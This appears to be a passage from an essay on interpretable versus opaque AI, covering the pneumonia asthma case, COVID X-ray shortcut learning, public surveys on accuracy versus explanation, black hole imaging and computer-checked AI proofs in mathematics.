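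Readable curves have limits too. A doctor notices the asthma term because she already knows that asthma is dangerous. If a curve is wrong about something she has no opinion about, the error will look like a discovery. London warns that interpretable models encourage people to mistake associations for causes, and Caruana and colleagues speculate about why risk jumps at ages 67 and 86 but concede that the jumps may not be real. Correcting the model also involves guesswork. Deleting the asthma term is easy, but the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care, so doctors can't tell from them how high the corrected risk should be.

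This case is strong evidence for interpretable models but only indirect evidence for post-hoc explanations. Plotting the network's average prediction with and without asthma might have exposed the pattern, but Caruana and colleagues did not test this.

### X-ray models that recognised the source of the image

Post-hoc explanations helped expose a fault in models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several widely reported studies. The 408 X-rays of COVID patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single US research hospital. A network could therefore separate COVID patients from the others by any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letter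 marking the patient's left or right side. Joseph Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), said that such a system can "just learn to recognize datasets" instead of disease.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to find out why. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The team also trained a second kind of network to alter an X-ray until it resembled one from the other group. This network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed side markers.

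They then checked these clues by editing images, which shows directly what changes the network's output. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between a COVID patient's X-ray and another patient's, and the network's estimated odds of COVID for the second patient rose about a millionfold. Only a few of 1,000 random swaps of the same size had as large an effect.

The explanations also revealed shortcuts that testing at another hospital could miss because they work at both. If men are more likely than women to have COVID at both hospitals, a network that can recognise sex from an X-ray will gain accuracy at both without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex at new hospitals, and that differences in patient positioning carried over between their datasets. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs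 of COVID.

The faulty models probably put few patients at risk. Imaging Technology News reports that several hospitals had installed one of them, but DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent. The research effort suffered more. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason.

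*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looks for shortcuts by testing the data instead of explaining a model. Each "detective" is a model that looks for one irrelevant feature, and if it can tell COVID images from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. This method is more systematic than looking at heat maps, but it can find only the shortcuts that someone has built a detective for.

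### Whether hospitals should require explanations

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Babic and colleagues could accept the findings without accepting that conclusion, because they allow that researchers may use post-hoc explanations to form hypotheses and improve a system, as happened here. Experts had weeks to study many images and ran experiments to check what they saw. A doctor who gets one heat map with one diagnosis has none of these advantages, and the clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues tested recovered little of the accuracy they had lost by using a biased model, even with explanations.

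Cinà and colleagues answer that explanations complement trials. Trials are slow and expensive, and they report that developers discard most models before that stage because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. This is a reasonable case for using explanations during development. But plausibility is an imperfect test, since London's examples include theories that seemed plausible and led to deaths. A developer who rejects every model that surprises doctors may also reject some that have found something new.

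*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even an approximate post hoc explanation can help clinicians understand how a model behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. In Haag's pooled experiments, however, the gain in accuracy was close to zero. The argument about justification doesn't depend on that result, since a doctor may owe a patient reasons even when giving them doesn't change the diagnosis, but the reasons have to be true to justify the decision.

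A 2025 review of the arguments, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This fits the evidence fairly well. A doctor who makes the final decision can check the model's output against test results and the patient's own account, which may expose an error.

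### What people choose when they cannot have both

Members of the public tend to agree with London about medicine. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 people who deliberated for five days. Jurors voted among three systems that gave less explanation the more accurate they were. They favoured accuracy in both medical scenarios, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to transplant patients, but gave explanation equal or greater weight in recruitment and criminal justice. Some wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their prospects, as a refused borrower also needs to do.

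Nussberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 2,500 people across several studies for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. People said interpretability mattered more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to sacrifice either interpretability or accuracy, they put accuracy first under those same conditions.

These results challenge Babic and colleagues' dialysis example, since allocating a scarce kidney raises the same question of fairness and the jurors still preferred accuracy. Their vote doesn't settle what is fair, especially to patients whom the more accurate system would treat worse, but it is a reason not to assume that patients would want to give up accuracy for explanations.

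Both studies also told people how accurate each system was and gave them no reason to doubt the figures. In practice, those figures may be in doubt. Someone who prefers a 95% accurate model to an 85% accurate one might choose differently on learning that the 95% was measured at the hospital where the developers trained the model. A better survey would ask people to choose between a model with a higher accuracy figure that nobody has checked at their hospital and one with a lower figure that has been checked there.

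### Images of black holes

Astronomers face a similar choice, though they have no patients to protect and cannot visit what they study. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data have large gaps, so many images fit them, and the software relies on assumptions to choose one. The analysis is also slow. The first image, published in 2019, used observations from 2017, and a 2025 image used data from 2021. Opaque machine-learning methods could speed up the analysis.

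*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) argues that astronomers can trust imaging methods they do not understand, under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must keep track of any bias their choices introduce. For a familiar kind of target, they must also have tested the method against established results. For anything new, such as detail finer than earlier images could show, the method's results must agree with those of independent methods.

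A search for asteroids in old Hubble images shows how checking a model's outputs can stand in for explaining them. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used them to train an opaque classifier, which then found 2,487 further candidates. Astronomers confirmed 1,701 of these, or 68%. That many doubtful positives might alarm a hospital using a diagnostic model, but they did little harm here because experts could look at each candidate. These checks made the discoveries trustworthy but could not show that the search was complete, because the experts could not check trails that the classifier had missed.

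PRIMO, a method that has produced an image of a black hole about twice as sharp as the original, is harder to trust. It is less opaque than a deep neural network, and its opacity concerns Doboszewski and Elder less than the fact that it learned what black holes look like from 30,720 simulated snapshots. The simulations relied on a mass estimate based partly on the earlier image of the same black hole, which was made from the same data. Any agreement between the two images is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

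In another of their examples, a network estimated the density of matter in simulated universes to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. It failed when researchers gave it galaxies from a different simulation program. It had apparently learned something specific to the first program, much as the X-ray networks had learned to recognise the source of an image.

Doboszewski and Elder see little need for interpretable methods when their conditions hold. Those conditions also help explain what went wrong in medicine. The COVID networks' training data did not meet the requirement for variety, because the data for each diagnosis came from a different source. The pneumonia model had plenty of data, but none of it could be used to check independently what would happen to asthmatic patients without intensive care.

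Astronomers do want to know why their simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, fail. No current simulation matches all of the observations, and astronomers cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the computation is too coarse. Tests can show that the simulations fail, but astronomers need to know which assumption is responsible to repair them. A hospital would likewise need to know why its model was failing to repair it.

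### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can verify an opaque system's answer without knowing how the system found it or relying on its past accuracy. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a separate program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

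This is much stronger support than a clinical trial can give a diagnostic model, because a trial shows that a model is usually right, whereas the checker confirms this particular proof. People still have to read the formal statement to make sure it means what they think it means, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Few decisions in medicine or lending can be formally checked in this way.

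Mathematicians want understanding as well as certainty about the answer. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, argued this in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but regard solving problems as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A proof that nobody follows shows that a statement is true but gives mathematicians no ideas to use elsewhere.

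Understanding can also start from a checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), describes OpenAI's computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and they could look for them knowing that a correct proof existed. Similarly, doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain decades before anyone worked out how.
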